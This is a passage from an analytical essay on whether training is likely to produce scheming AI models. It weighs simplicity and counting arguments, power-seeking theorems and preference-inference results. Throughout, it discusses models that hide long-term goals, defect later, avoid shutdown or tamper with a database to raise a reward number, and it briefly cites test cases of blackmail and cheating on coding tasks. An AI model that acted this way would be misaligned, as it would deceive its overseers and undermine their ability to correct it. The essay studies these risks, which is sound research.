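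In Hubinger's terms, that extra length is the length of a pointer to a place in the world model. Pleasure may be a simpler concept than *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty, but the instruction "go for that" isn't obviously longer when "that" is *wabi-sabi*. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, it could give each one a different 50-bit address. Carlsmith estimates that, at one parameter per bit, pointing at the intended goal would take at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

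Whether 50 parameters is a small difference depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, 50 bits favour the schemer by a quadrillion to one, the same factor by which the line beat the lookup table. If SGD responds only to savings that noticeably improve the score, a difference of 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matters. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a model's probability is proportional to its simplicity, and his reassurance depends on that. Hubinger says that developers are probably some number of bits "underwater", but doesn't claim to know how many. A modest change to training might be enough to make up for 10 bits, while 10,000 may require developers to redesign training altogether.

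The number of parameters the machinery needs is just as uncertain. Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about the value of reward, or about when to defect, could take extra parameters and so cancel the advantage of a simpler goal. When a questioner at the talk raised a similar worry, Hubinger answered that a schemer does this reasoning while it runs, which takes more computation but no more information in its weights. Byrnes adds that anyone who asks about very capable AI is already assuming that it can plan and deceive. If so, a capable model with the intended goal has most of the same machinery, and the bottom row of the table is closer to the truth than the row above it.

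Hubinger answers that part of the disadvantage of scheming is slowness, and he accepts that schemers are slower. Training that favoured fast models would therefore make schemers less likely. He thinks developers won't want it, because fast models generalise badly. He cites one set of translation experiments in which networks did worst on new data at about the size where they could first fit the training data, and larger networks did better. He takes this as evidence that a bias towards simple methods, even slow ones, makes networks useful.

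The same arithmetic can count against hidden goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes an AI that explains observations without pursuing goals, and considers whether some of its theories might secretly contain an agent. Adding 10 bits of instructions for an agent would make a theory 1,024 times less probable, and would probably make its predictions worse. The alternative here is a theory with no agent in it, so all of the instructions needed to specify the hidden agent count against the theory that contains it, whereas both models in Hubinger's comparison are already agents.

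### A parody of the simplicity argument

Belrose and Pope offer a second parody, this time of the simplicity argument for scheming. In it, a network that overfits can do something very simple on unseen inputs, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated, so overfitting is simpler and SGD should prefer it. They consider this about as plausible as the original argument, and they reject both because the parody's conclusion is false.

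The parody leaves out most of the information needed to specify an overfitted network. A network that gives the same answer to every unseen addition problem still has to get the 992 training problems right. Storing those answers takes about 14 bits each, or roughly 14,000 bits in total, which is far more than a program for addition takes. If the network instead computes the training answers by adding, it also needs a way to recognise the training problems.

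A schemer can work out the right answers from what it knows about its trainers instead of storing them, so the parody doesn't refute the argument about schemers. But the parody does draw attention to an extra requirement in both cases, which is some way of telling when to behave differently.

Belrose and Pope also object that "simple" may be just another word for "likely". Carlsmith responds by separating trivial simplicity from two substantive kinds. One is the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's method in a language such as Python. The other is the number of parameters the network uses for that method. He prefers the second, because SGD has a limited number of parameters to work with, and a method that uses fewer of them leaves more for other ways of earning reward. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal, but that the difference may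 be very small.

The first kind depends on the choice of language. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that *any* prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, one that gives short names to whatever the prior makes probable. The usual reply is that changing the language changes lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. That is good enough for the addition example, where the gap is thousands of bits, but not for the table above, where 5 or 15 bits decide the outcome and a change of language could reverse it.

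### Do these counts describe neural networks?

Belrose doubts that any of this reasoning about programs applies to neural networks. She says that no physical computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, and that gradient descent works very differently. Hubinger agrees that the method is wrong in many ways as a model of deep learning. He says he brought it up only to show what is wrong with counting functions, and that the right approach is to use the most realistic prior that people can still reason about.

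The obvious thing to count is weight settings, but Alex Turner says that Hubinger's numbers don't fit such a count. There cannot be "only one saint" (Turner's term for a Christ) among weight settings, because every model, whether saint or schemer, has an enormous number of versions. Reordering the 1,000 neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged, and there are about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to do it. Hubinger replies that the phrase came from a talk in which he was explaining the argument at a very high level. But when someone at that talk asked whether he meant functions or weights, he said that the match between them was "pretty close" to one-to-one, whereas his exercise about the line depends on the match being far from one-to-one.

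Turner also asks how anyone could do such a count, given how little people know about which weight settings produce which goals. The claim that more *weight settings* produce schemers than saints is a factual claim about networks and could be false, even if it is plausible that a list of goals would contain more schemers. Belrose points to existing mathematical descriptions of very wide networks with random weights as a more realistic prior. Hubinger says that this is exactly the sort of counting argument he likes, but that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties. Belrose invites him to make such an argument and says she has never seen one.

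Carlsmith notes that if training favoured simplicity so strongly that it always found the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. He doubts this would happen. One could reply that whatever matters in training becomes simpler for the model to pursue, but then the intended goal and reward become simpler too. A schemer would also have less reason to scheme if SGD will replace its goal with a simpler one whatever it does, because scheming couldn't protect the goal.

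All these counts assume that the path training takes has little effect on the final model. Hubinger leans slightly towards that assumption, but he also has an argument for the case where it fails. Early in training, a model picks up rough stand-ins for what its trainers want, such as going to the right of the screen in a game where the coins are usually there. Later it learns a great deal about the world, including what its trainers actually want, but it still acts on the stand-ins. Gradient descent could correct these one at a time, gaining a little from each correction. Or it could extend them into long-term goals, and the model's existing planning would then lead it to do exactly what the trainers want for the time being. Hubinger thinks the second route is shorter and brings a larger immediate gain. The stand-ins then remain uncorrected, because they no longer affect the model's score.

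## The view that the world's structure constrains beliefs but not goals

In Hubinger's account of how a schemer might arise, a model's knowledge keeps improving while its goals stay as crude as they were early in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky has a general reason to expect something like this, because he thinks the order in the world, which makes learning possible, favours accurate beliefs but not any particular goal.

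### Generality in an orderly universe

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in 2017 that AI could not improve itself explosively. One of his reasons was that general intelligence does not exist, because no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. In a reply that MIRI published that December, Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but denied that it limits AI, arguing that a machine only has to cope with the kinds of problems that our universe produces.

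He compares several ways of predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. If the tosses go heads, tails, tails, over and over, Laplace's rule settles on 1/3 for heads, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts each toss with near certainty. Solomonoff's method would eventually find any pattern that a short program can generate. Each of these is more general than the one before, judged by the sequences the real world tends to produce.

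General methods do get worse results elsewhere in exchange, but Yudkowsky points out that the loss is small. Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability about 25 times lower than predicting 50-50 on every toss does. If the coin lands heads 730 times instead, Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability about 10⁴⁶ times higher.

Human intelligence is general in the same limited sense. People can walk on the Moon, though none of their ancestors lived there, because the Moon has the same physics as the Earth. They would be helpless in a universe where the charge of the next electron had nothing to do with the charge of the previous ones. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* adds that the theorem would also be compatible with an AI equivalent to the whole world's research system, running a thousand times faster.

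### What corrects a wrong goal?

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that when a belief is wrong, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and gradient descent can then fix whatever produced them. Questions about what the world is like have more or less one answer, so different learners are pushed towards it. But a choice of goals has "unbounded degrees of freedom", and reality does not hit back at a goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong on others.

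This is consistent with the reply to Chollet, which relies on the world's order to explain why learners do well on new cases, if that order narrows down beliefs but leaves goals open. For example, suppose one model that manages a warehouse has the goal of keeping the shelves full, and another has the goal of making the stock database show a high number. Both need the same knowledge of suppliers, lorries and shelves, and they behave identically as long as the only way to raise the number is to fill the shelves.

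Suppose both models can now edit the database. If a model wrongly believes that there are 40 boxes on a shelf that holds 30, it will promise a delivery it can't make, and it can learn from the failure. A model whose goal is a high number edits the database and gets the result it predicted. It has made no mistake about the world, so more experience won't change its goal, and only people who dislike the outcome can change it.

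The contrast between beliefs and goals is less sharp during training. Gradient descent changes a network when its outputs score badly, whether the cause is a false belief or an unwanted goal, and it leaves both alone when they don't affect the score. The cubic rule that agreed with "output equals input" on three examples was a false belief that didn't affect the score. But a bias towards simple beliefs tends to help on new cases, because the world has simple regularities. *AGI Ruin* says there is no corresponding simple core that would make a goal come out as intended. If that is right, a bias towards simple goals would help only if the intended goal happened to be simple.

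As evidence, Yudkowsky cites human evolution, the one known case in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants. It produced people whose abilities extended to landing on the Moon, but who also invented contraception to avoid having children. He concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment" once capabilities generalise far.

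Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent. Natural selection can change a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think gradient descent more closely resembles learning within a human brain. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in that case "you do get what you train for".

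They are right that selection gave much coarser control, and a single case would be weak evidence even if the match were closer. But finer control over a network doesn't help with differences that never show up in training. In the warehouse example, gradient descent could adjust every weight and still have no basis for favoring one model over the other until somebody gave the models access to the database.

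### Counting goals in a fixed environment

Goals may have predictable consequences even if the world's structure doesn't constrain them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. He calls this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith's strict counting argument depends on a similar claim in its second step, that a wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme.

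Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of the thesis into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They fix an environment, meaning a set of states and the moves between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal agent moves to collect as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues ask which moves are optimal for most reward functions.

In a small example, a robot can press its own off-switch or go through a door. Behind the door it can choose between a library and a workshop. Whichever of the three it chooses, it stays there for good, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3:

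| Reward for being off | Reward for the library | Reward for the workshop | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off-switch |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off-switch |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Door |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Door |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Door |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Door |

The door is best in four cases out of six. Turner and colleagues prove such results by swapping rewards. In any case where the off-switch is best, exchanging the rewards for being off and being in the library puts the best outcome behind the door. Each case in which the off-switch is best therefore has its own partner in which the door is best, so the door is best in at least as many cases as the off-switch. The workshop adds further cases in which the door is best. The argument works for any three reward values, so it doesn't depend on how the rewards were chosen.

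More rooms make the tendency stronger. With 1,000 rooms behind the door and a different reward for each outcome, the off-switch is best in only one in 1,001 of the possible arrangements. Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to the video game *Pac-Man*, where a ghost can end the game at once but survival leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions favour survival, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

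They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could get from there across many possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it is off and 2/3 once it is through the door, because it can then take the better of two rewards. For most goals in this example, the best move is the one that leads to more power.

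### The same symmetry as in the search theorem

The six reward functions in the table are closed under permutation, the condition under which no search method beats another. It seems odd that the same symmetry produces a definite tendency in the table but no advantage for any search method.

The two results concern different questions about the same list. The no-free-lunch result is that if the robot has to commit to one of the three outcomes without knowing the rewards, its average reward over the six cases is 2, whichever outcome it picks. A robot that knows its rewards gets 3 every time, and it finds this reward behind the door in four of the six cases. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so no outcome is a better guess than another, and a group of two outcomes is twice as likely to contain the best as a group of one.

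The asymmetry is in the environment. After the rewards are shuffled, the door still leads to two outcomes and the off-switch to one. A no-free-lunch theorem about functions includes no fixed structure of this kind. Counting goals can lead to definite conclusions only because the world in which an agent pursues them has such structure.

The count still depends on which outcomes are listed separately. If rewards could depend only on whether the robot is on or off, there would be two arrangements instead of six, and each move would be best in one of them. Van Fraassen's cubes raised the same difficulty, although here the designer of an environment often has good reason to treat the library and the workshop as different outcomes.

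Turning the count into a probability also requires weighting the reward functions. Turner and colleagues note that they weight every permutation equally when they say "most" reward functions, but that some may be likelier in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. As with the count of schemer goals, a strong enough bias in training would outweigh even the 1,000-to-1 odds in favor of the door in the example with a thousand rooms.

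An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for more goals, either. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Such numbers could describe a ring road that reaches three towns and a direct road that reaches two of them. The ring road leaves more options open, but it is a detour for the two-thirds of drivers who are going to a town on the direct road.

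### From optimal agents to trained models

The theorems describe optimal agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they expected their main conclusions to carry over.

Turner later warned against applying the theorems to trained models in this way. Turner argues that in modern training methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network's weights, and that training with a reward function doesn't by itself produce a model that tries to maximise that function. A theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions therefore doesn't predict what most trained networks will do. Turner now regrets the thousands of hours spent proving such theorems because of this confusion between reward and goals.

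A critic had raised a related objection in an online discussion. The critic argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, more like a giant cheat sheet than a skill, so studying it could mislead people about real agents. Turner first defended the theorems as a useful simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow. Turner has since written that the critic was right about optimal policies, but still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for goals that a model represents internally and uses for planning.

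The case that matters for scheming is that of capable planners with long-term goals. The theorems can support the claim that if training produces such planners, many of those goals will give them reasons to avoid shutdown. They don't show that training does produce such planners, and Belrose and Pope doubt that it does.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the instrumental convergence thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and models her desires as a function that gives each possible world a number for how much she likes it. He assumes that the number we should expect is the same for every world, that the actual number is as likely to be above this expectation as below it by the same amount, and that the numbers for different worlds are independent. He then asks what she will probably do if she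 is rational.

In a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of two actions, however clever or destructive one of them may be. This follows from another swap. Any set of desires she might have is as likely as its reverse, in which she likes each world less than expected by the amount she previously liked it more, and vice versa. Reversing her desires in this way also reverses her preference between the two actions.

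The robot example differs because the robot chose its room, which made the door twice as likely as the off-switch to be best. If a coin toss had decided between the library and the workshop, the door would have been worth the average of the two rewards. It would then have been better than the off-switch in two of the six cases, worse in two and equally good in two. Having more possible outcomes makes an action more attractive only if the agent can later choose among them.

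With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be chosen. Gallow shows that if Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action that could lead to many different worlds has a value close to the average, because her likes and dislikes partly cancel out, so it is seldom her favourite. In one of his illustrations with three actions, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. With *n* actions, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three actions and 12.5% for four, so no action is very unlikely when there are only a few.

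Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of decisions. She tends to preserve her desires and to make choices that give her more choices later. The second bias matches the robot's preference for the door. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. For example, an agent that wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

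The biases can also conflict. An action that keeps options open is part of more plans, but those plans may leave more to chance. In a discussion of the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that he has "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a given decision. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not help much with prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

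The tendency to preserve desires is the most important of Gallow's biases for scheming, because the best-known reason to scheme is to protect one's goals from modification. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes this bias, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's assumption is very close to a uniform prior over goals. He grants it for the sake of argument, but notes that training Sia for a task may well make her more likely to want to do it. Even under this assumption, he thinks the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. Other priors could make the biases much stronger or reverse them, which is why Gallow calls for more empirical work and less speculation.

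### One pattern of behaviour, many possible preferences

A different theorem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The usual methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both what a person wants and how that person gets from wants to actions.

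Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between wants and actions a planner. A planner takes a reward function and returns a way of behaving. Suppose a café customer always chooses tea over coffee. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice | Which drink the reward favours |
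|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the drink with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Picks the drink with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea | Neither |

Suppose three customers order the same drink every day. The first maximises a reward function R, the second minimises −R, and the third has no preference. A helpful waiter would want to treat them very differently, but couldn't tell them apart by their orders. More generally, *any* reward function fits any behaviour, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

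Watching the customer for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what they would do in every possible situation. The paper also cites an earlier result on how much an agent can lose when it doesn't know the reward function. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any course of action could have caused under any reward function.

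Simplicity was the way out of the no-free-lunch theorem for prediction, as Lattimore and Hutter showed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't work here. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can calculate the behaviour, so no combination can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Yet the three odd-looking combinations below are hardly any more complicated than that:

- The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the highest reward.
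- The reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the lowest.
- The reward is always 0, and the planner simply produces the behaviour.

A sensible account of someone's wants and weaknesses contains much more. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of every such bias and specify which choices count as mistakes. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between and within cultures, and even one person's answers can change over time.

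Suppose, for illustration, that it takes a million bits to describe a person's behaviour, 20 more to describe one of the odd combinations, and 10,000 more to describe the sensible one. A simplicity prior then favours the odd combination by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁸⁰. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible account adds only two minus signs, which take very few bits. If they take five, the prior favours the person's real values over their exact opposite by only 32 to 1, and no observation of the person's behaviour can improve those odds.

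As in other arguments from simplicity, the result depends on the programming language, and the sensible account could be the shortest in a contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable languages can express the operations needed for the odd combinations in a few lines. They conjecture that the sensible account is much longer, and support this with qualitative arguments, such as that no one has yet found a simple method.

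People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and connect the need for them with Hume's view that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. A machine meant to learn human preferences would also need some of these assumptions.

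The theorem supports the contrast between beliefs and goals, but it doesn't show that training will produce schemers. It shows that preferences can remain unknown even when behaviour is completely known, whereas the problem with schemers is that training reveals only part of a model's behaviour. The customer's three descriptions agree about behaviour in every possible situation, but a schemer and an honest model eventually do different things.

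### Labels, texts and behaviour

One reply to this contrast is that learners can generalize from human conventions as well as from physical facts. Calling a tomato a vegetable is a convention, since botanists class it as a fruit. Yet a network trained on photographs labelled the way a greengrocer sorts produce can learn to classify new photographs of tomatoes as vegetables. People's labels, rather than the world, corrected its mistakes in training, and its inductive bias extended the labels to new photographs as people intended. A network might learn the convention of "what a good assistant would do" in the same way.

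This is a serious problem for any claim that only physical facts generalise. It leaves open whether a model that can recognise good behaviour will also want to behave well, since a schemer needs to recognise good behaviour too. *AGI Ruin* says that developers can score a model's outputs but have no general method for giving it particular inner properties or checking that it has them. Labels also contain mistakes. If raters regularly prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the best prediction of their ratings will include that error, and a model that maximises the ratings will exploit it. People can easily check whether a photograph shows a tomato, but not whether a complicated plan is a good one.

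A second reply is that human values are facts about the world, and text is full of information about them. People constantly describe what they want, what they regret and which of their neighbours' choices were foolish. A model that learns to predict such text has to learn the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour alone. Barnett and colleagues go further, arguing that models take on the values in their data. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had listed bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts, as evidence of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are "distinctly human, not alien".

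A model with human-like motives may still be unsafe, because people sometimes behave well under supervision for ulterior reasons. Text contains many people's values, including cruel ones, and something still has to determine which of them a model acts on. Predicting what people would call a mistake is a factual task, and a model can learn to do it without adopting their judgment as the standard for its own actions. *AGI Ruin* adds that words record only the surface of human thought, so a model can imitate what people write without thinking as they do.

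Yudkowsky and Soares say that many possible goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including poisoning everyone, but that goal is implausible without specific evidence. This is a good objection to simply counting goals. However, we trust the coworker because of long experience with people who share food, including what they did when they had a chance to do harm. Experience with AI models is growing quickly, but it includes few cases in which a model had a real opportunity to take control.

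The third reply is that only behaviour needs to generalise. If a model does the right thing in every situation, it doesn't matter whether it maximises R, minimises −R or has no goals. Behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, and networks are good at extending such functions to new inputs. Belrose and Pope's doubts about goal slots lead naturally to this position. On this view, the theorem about tea and coffee isn't a problem for a system that only has to act as people do.

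More than one behaviour can fit the training cases and generalise to new ones. For example, "fill the shelves" and "raise the number in the database" may agree on every training case, and both extend smoothly to new cases. Developers can add examples in which the two require different actions, as long as they think of those examples and can create them safely. *AGI Ruin* argues that they cannot do this for the most dangerous situations, because they would have to let a model try to deceive or kill its operators to score the attempt.

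Imitation also fails where people have no behaviour to imitate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers often prefer to infer rewards rather than copy actions when a machine has to outperform people or work in a new environment. For a task that no human can do, "behave as intended" means something only if the machine can work out what people would want. That requires the same assumptions about human wants and mistakes that behaviour and simplicity do not supply.

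## What makes some functions likelier than others in neural network training

Many functions fit a network's training data, and the one the network ends up computing determines what it does with new inputs. This is true whether it learns from labels, text or human behaviour. The addition experiment shows that training does not pick evenly among these functions, but it doesn't show why. The reason could be the data, the network's architecture (how its units connect and the usual spread of its starting weights) or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Researchers have tried to separate these by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

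### Real and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, changed the data. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. One of their networks, a small version of an image classifier called Inception, has about 1.65 million weights. They trained it on 50,000 of the photographs, once with the true labels and once with random ones:

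| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Random labels amount to a draw from the uniform prior over functions. The network trained on them did as badly on new images as blind guessing, which gets 10% right. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner must do this badly under that prior.

The experiment also undermined the standard explanation of why learning works, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out for philosophers. That explanation relies on the guarantee that, for rules from a limited class, the error on a large sample is close to the error overall. Inception fitted all 50,000 random labels, which it could not have done if, despite its size, it could reach only such a limited class in practice.

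A larger network fitted about 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. Networks could even fit labels to images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, accuracy on new images fell steadily as the random share grew, because the networks learned the patterns that remained in the data and memorised the random labels.

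Learning therefore requires order in the data, but order alone isn't enough. Even when the training images are correctly labelled, there are 10^10,000 ways to label the other 10,000 images, and a network flexible enough to memorise random labels can produce a great many of them.

### Measuring the order in real labels

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) measures how orderly real labels are by compressing them. A trained classifier gives each possible label of an image a probability. If the right label has probability q, a suitable code can store it in about log₂(1/q) bits, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit. Without a classifier, each of ten equally likely labels takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Recovering the labels also requires the classifier, so the total includes the length of its description.

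Suppose a classifier compresses 50,000 labels to half a bit each, and describing the classifier takes another 50,000 bits. The total is 75,000 bits, compared with 166,000 for a plain list. If all lists of labels were equally likely, the probability of saving 91,000 bits would be about 2^−91,000. Goldblum and colleagues found large savings on CIFAR-10 and on most of a varied group of data tables, which let them reject the hypothesis of uniformly random labels with extreme confidence.

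They also use compression to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If the labels are uniformly random, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

average loss ≥ ln C − (ln 2 ÷ n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

Here C is the number of classes, n is the number of labels, K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier in bits, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. The loss on one label is ln(1/q), so blind guessing has an average loss of ln C.

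The proof starts from the fact that a classifier with a low loss provides a short code for the labels. Random labels almost never have a short code, because the probability of saving k bits is at most about 2^−k. So the classifier's own description must contain at least as many bits as the classifier saves on the labels.

With a million random labels in ten classes, giving every class equal probability produces a loss of about 2.303. For a classifier with a 10,000-bit description, and δ set at one in a million, the loss is at least about 2.296 (ignoring c), which means giving the right labels a typical probability of 10.07% instead of 10%. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, which averages over functions and concerns unseen inputs, this one applies to almost every individual set of random labels, even if the classifier was trained on them.

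The inequality also explains how Inception could fit random labels. It had to store about 166,000 bits of information about them, only a tenth of a bit for each of its 1.65 million weights.

### From weights to functions

Architecture matters because training adjusts weights and only indirectly chooses a function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use the term parameter-function map for the relation between a network's weights and the function it computes. As with Hubinger's spare bits, some functions can have far more weight settings than others, so random weights produce them more often, and researchers can measure this in networks.

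The smallest example is a single unit with n inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. If there are two inputs and the first weight is the larger in size, the function depends only on the signs of the weights:

| Signs of the two weights | Output for 0, 0 | Output for 0, 1 | Output for 1, 0 | Output for 1, 1 | Number of 1s |
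|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −, − | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −, + | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +, − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +, + | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each combination of signs gives a different number of 1s. If the second weight is larger, the middle two rows swap their numbers of 1s, but each of the four numbers still occurs once. So if each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the function "always 0" has probability 1/4. A uniform prior over the 16 functions of two inputs would give it 1/16.

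*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for any number of inputs. Whatever the sizes of the weights, each of the 2ⁿ combinations of signs produces a different number of 1s. Every number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 therefore has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and since "always 0" is the only function with no 1s, its probability is also 2⁻ⁿ. With seven inputs, that is 1/128. A uniform prior over the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven inputs would give it a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

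The theorem requires that the distribution of weights stay the same when any weight changes sign, as a bell curve centred on zero does. It also requires exact ties to have probability zero, because two combinations of signs could otherwise give the same number of 1s. The unit must also have no threshold term, an adjustable constant that most real units add to the sum. Without one, an input of all zeros always gives a sum of zero and an output of 0, so the other constant function, "always 1", has a probability of zero. Mingard and colleagues show that adding a threshold term strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions.

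A single unit can compute only 6 of the 16 functions of two inputs. For example, no choice of weights makes it output 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Mingard and colleagues prove that adding layers to very wide networks of a standard type increases the bias towards lopsided functions, so the bias in those networks is not just a result of limits on what they can compute.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a network that can compute almost every function of seven inputs, with two layers of 40 units between the inputs and the output. They set its weights at random up to 10 billion times and recorded the resulting functions. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10 billion draws would be about 10⁻¹⁹. But many functions came up repeatedly, and the r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r × ln 2¹²⁸).

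By this rule, the most common function appears in about 1% of draws, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is an extrapolation, since 10 billion draws can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude. The common functions were also simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. The theory that Valle Pérez and colleagues use to explain this proves that any bias a network has will favour simple functions, but not that the network has a bias.

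Language models have a similar bias before they see any text. Goldblum and colleagues gave copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, random weights and used them to generate sequences of ten binary digits. Repetitive sequences, such as ten 0s or alternating 0s and 1s, were exponentially more common than irregular ones. Trained copies of GPT-2 preferred repetitive sequences even more strongly, so training reinforced the bias in this case.

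### How strong the bias has to be

A bias towards simple functions could accompany good generalisation without causing it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by varying the strength of the bias. They used networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, because larger random weights weaken the bias in these networks. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs to a function of seven bits and tested them on the other 64.

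On simple target functions, networks whose starting weights were typically eight times as large made many more mistakes than networks with smaller ones. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly. For comparison, Mingard and colleagues included a learner that picks uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data. It did no better than chance on any target, even the simplest.

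Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with the larger weights, which weakened the bias toward simple functions, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was not enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions.

There are about 2^K functions with a complexity of K bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. The networks with smaller weights came close to this. If the probability instead falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level is proportional to 2^(0.2K), so 120-bit functions are together about a million times as likely as 20-bit ones. Such a network is more likely to produce any particular simple function than any particular complex one, but it nearly always produces a complex one. The formula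 for the odds of a schemer involves the same trade-off between numbers and average probabilities.

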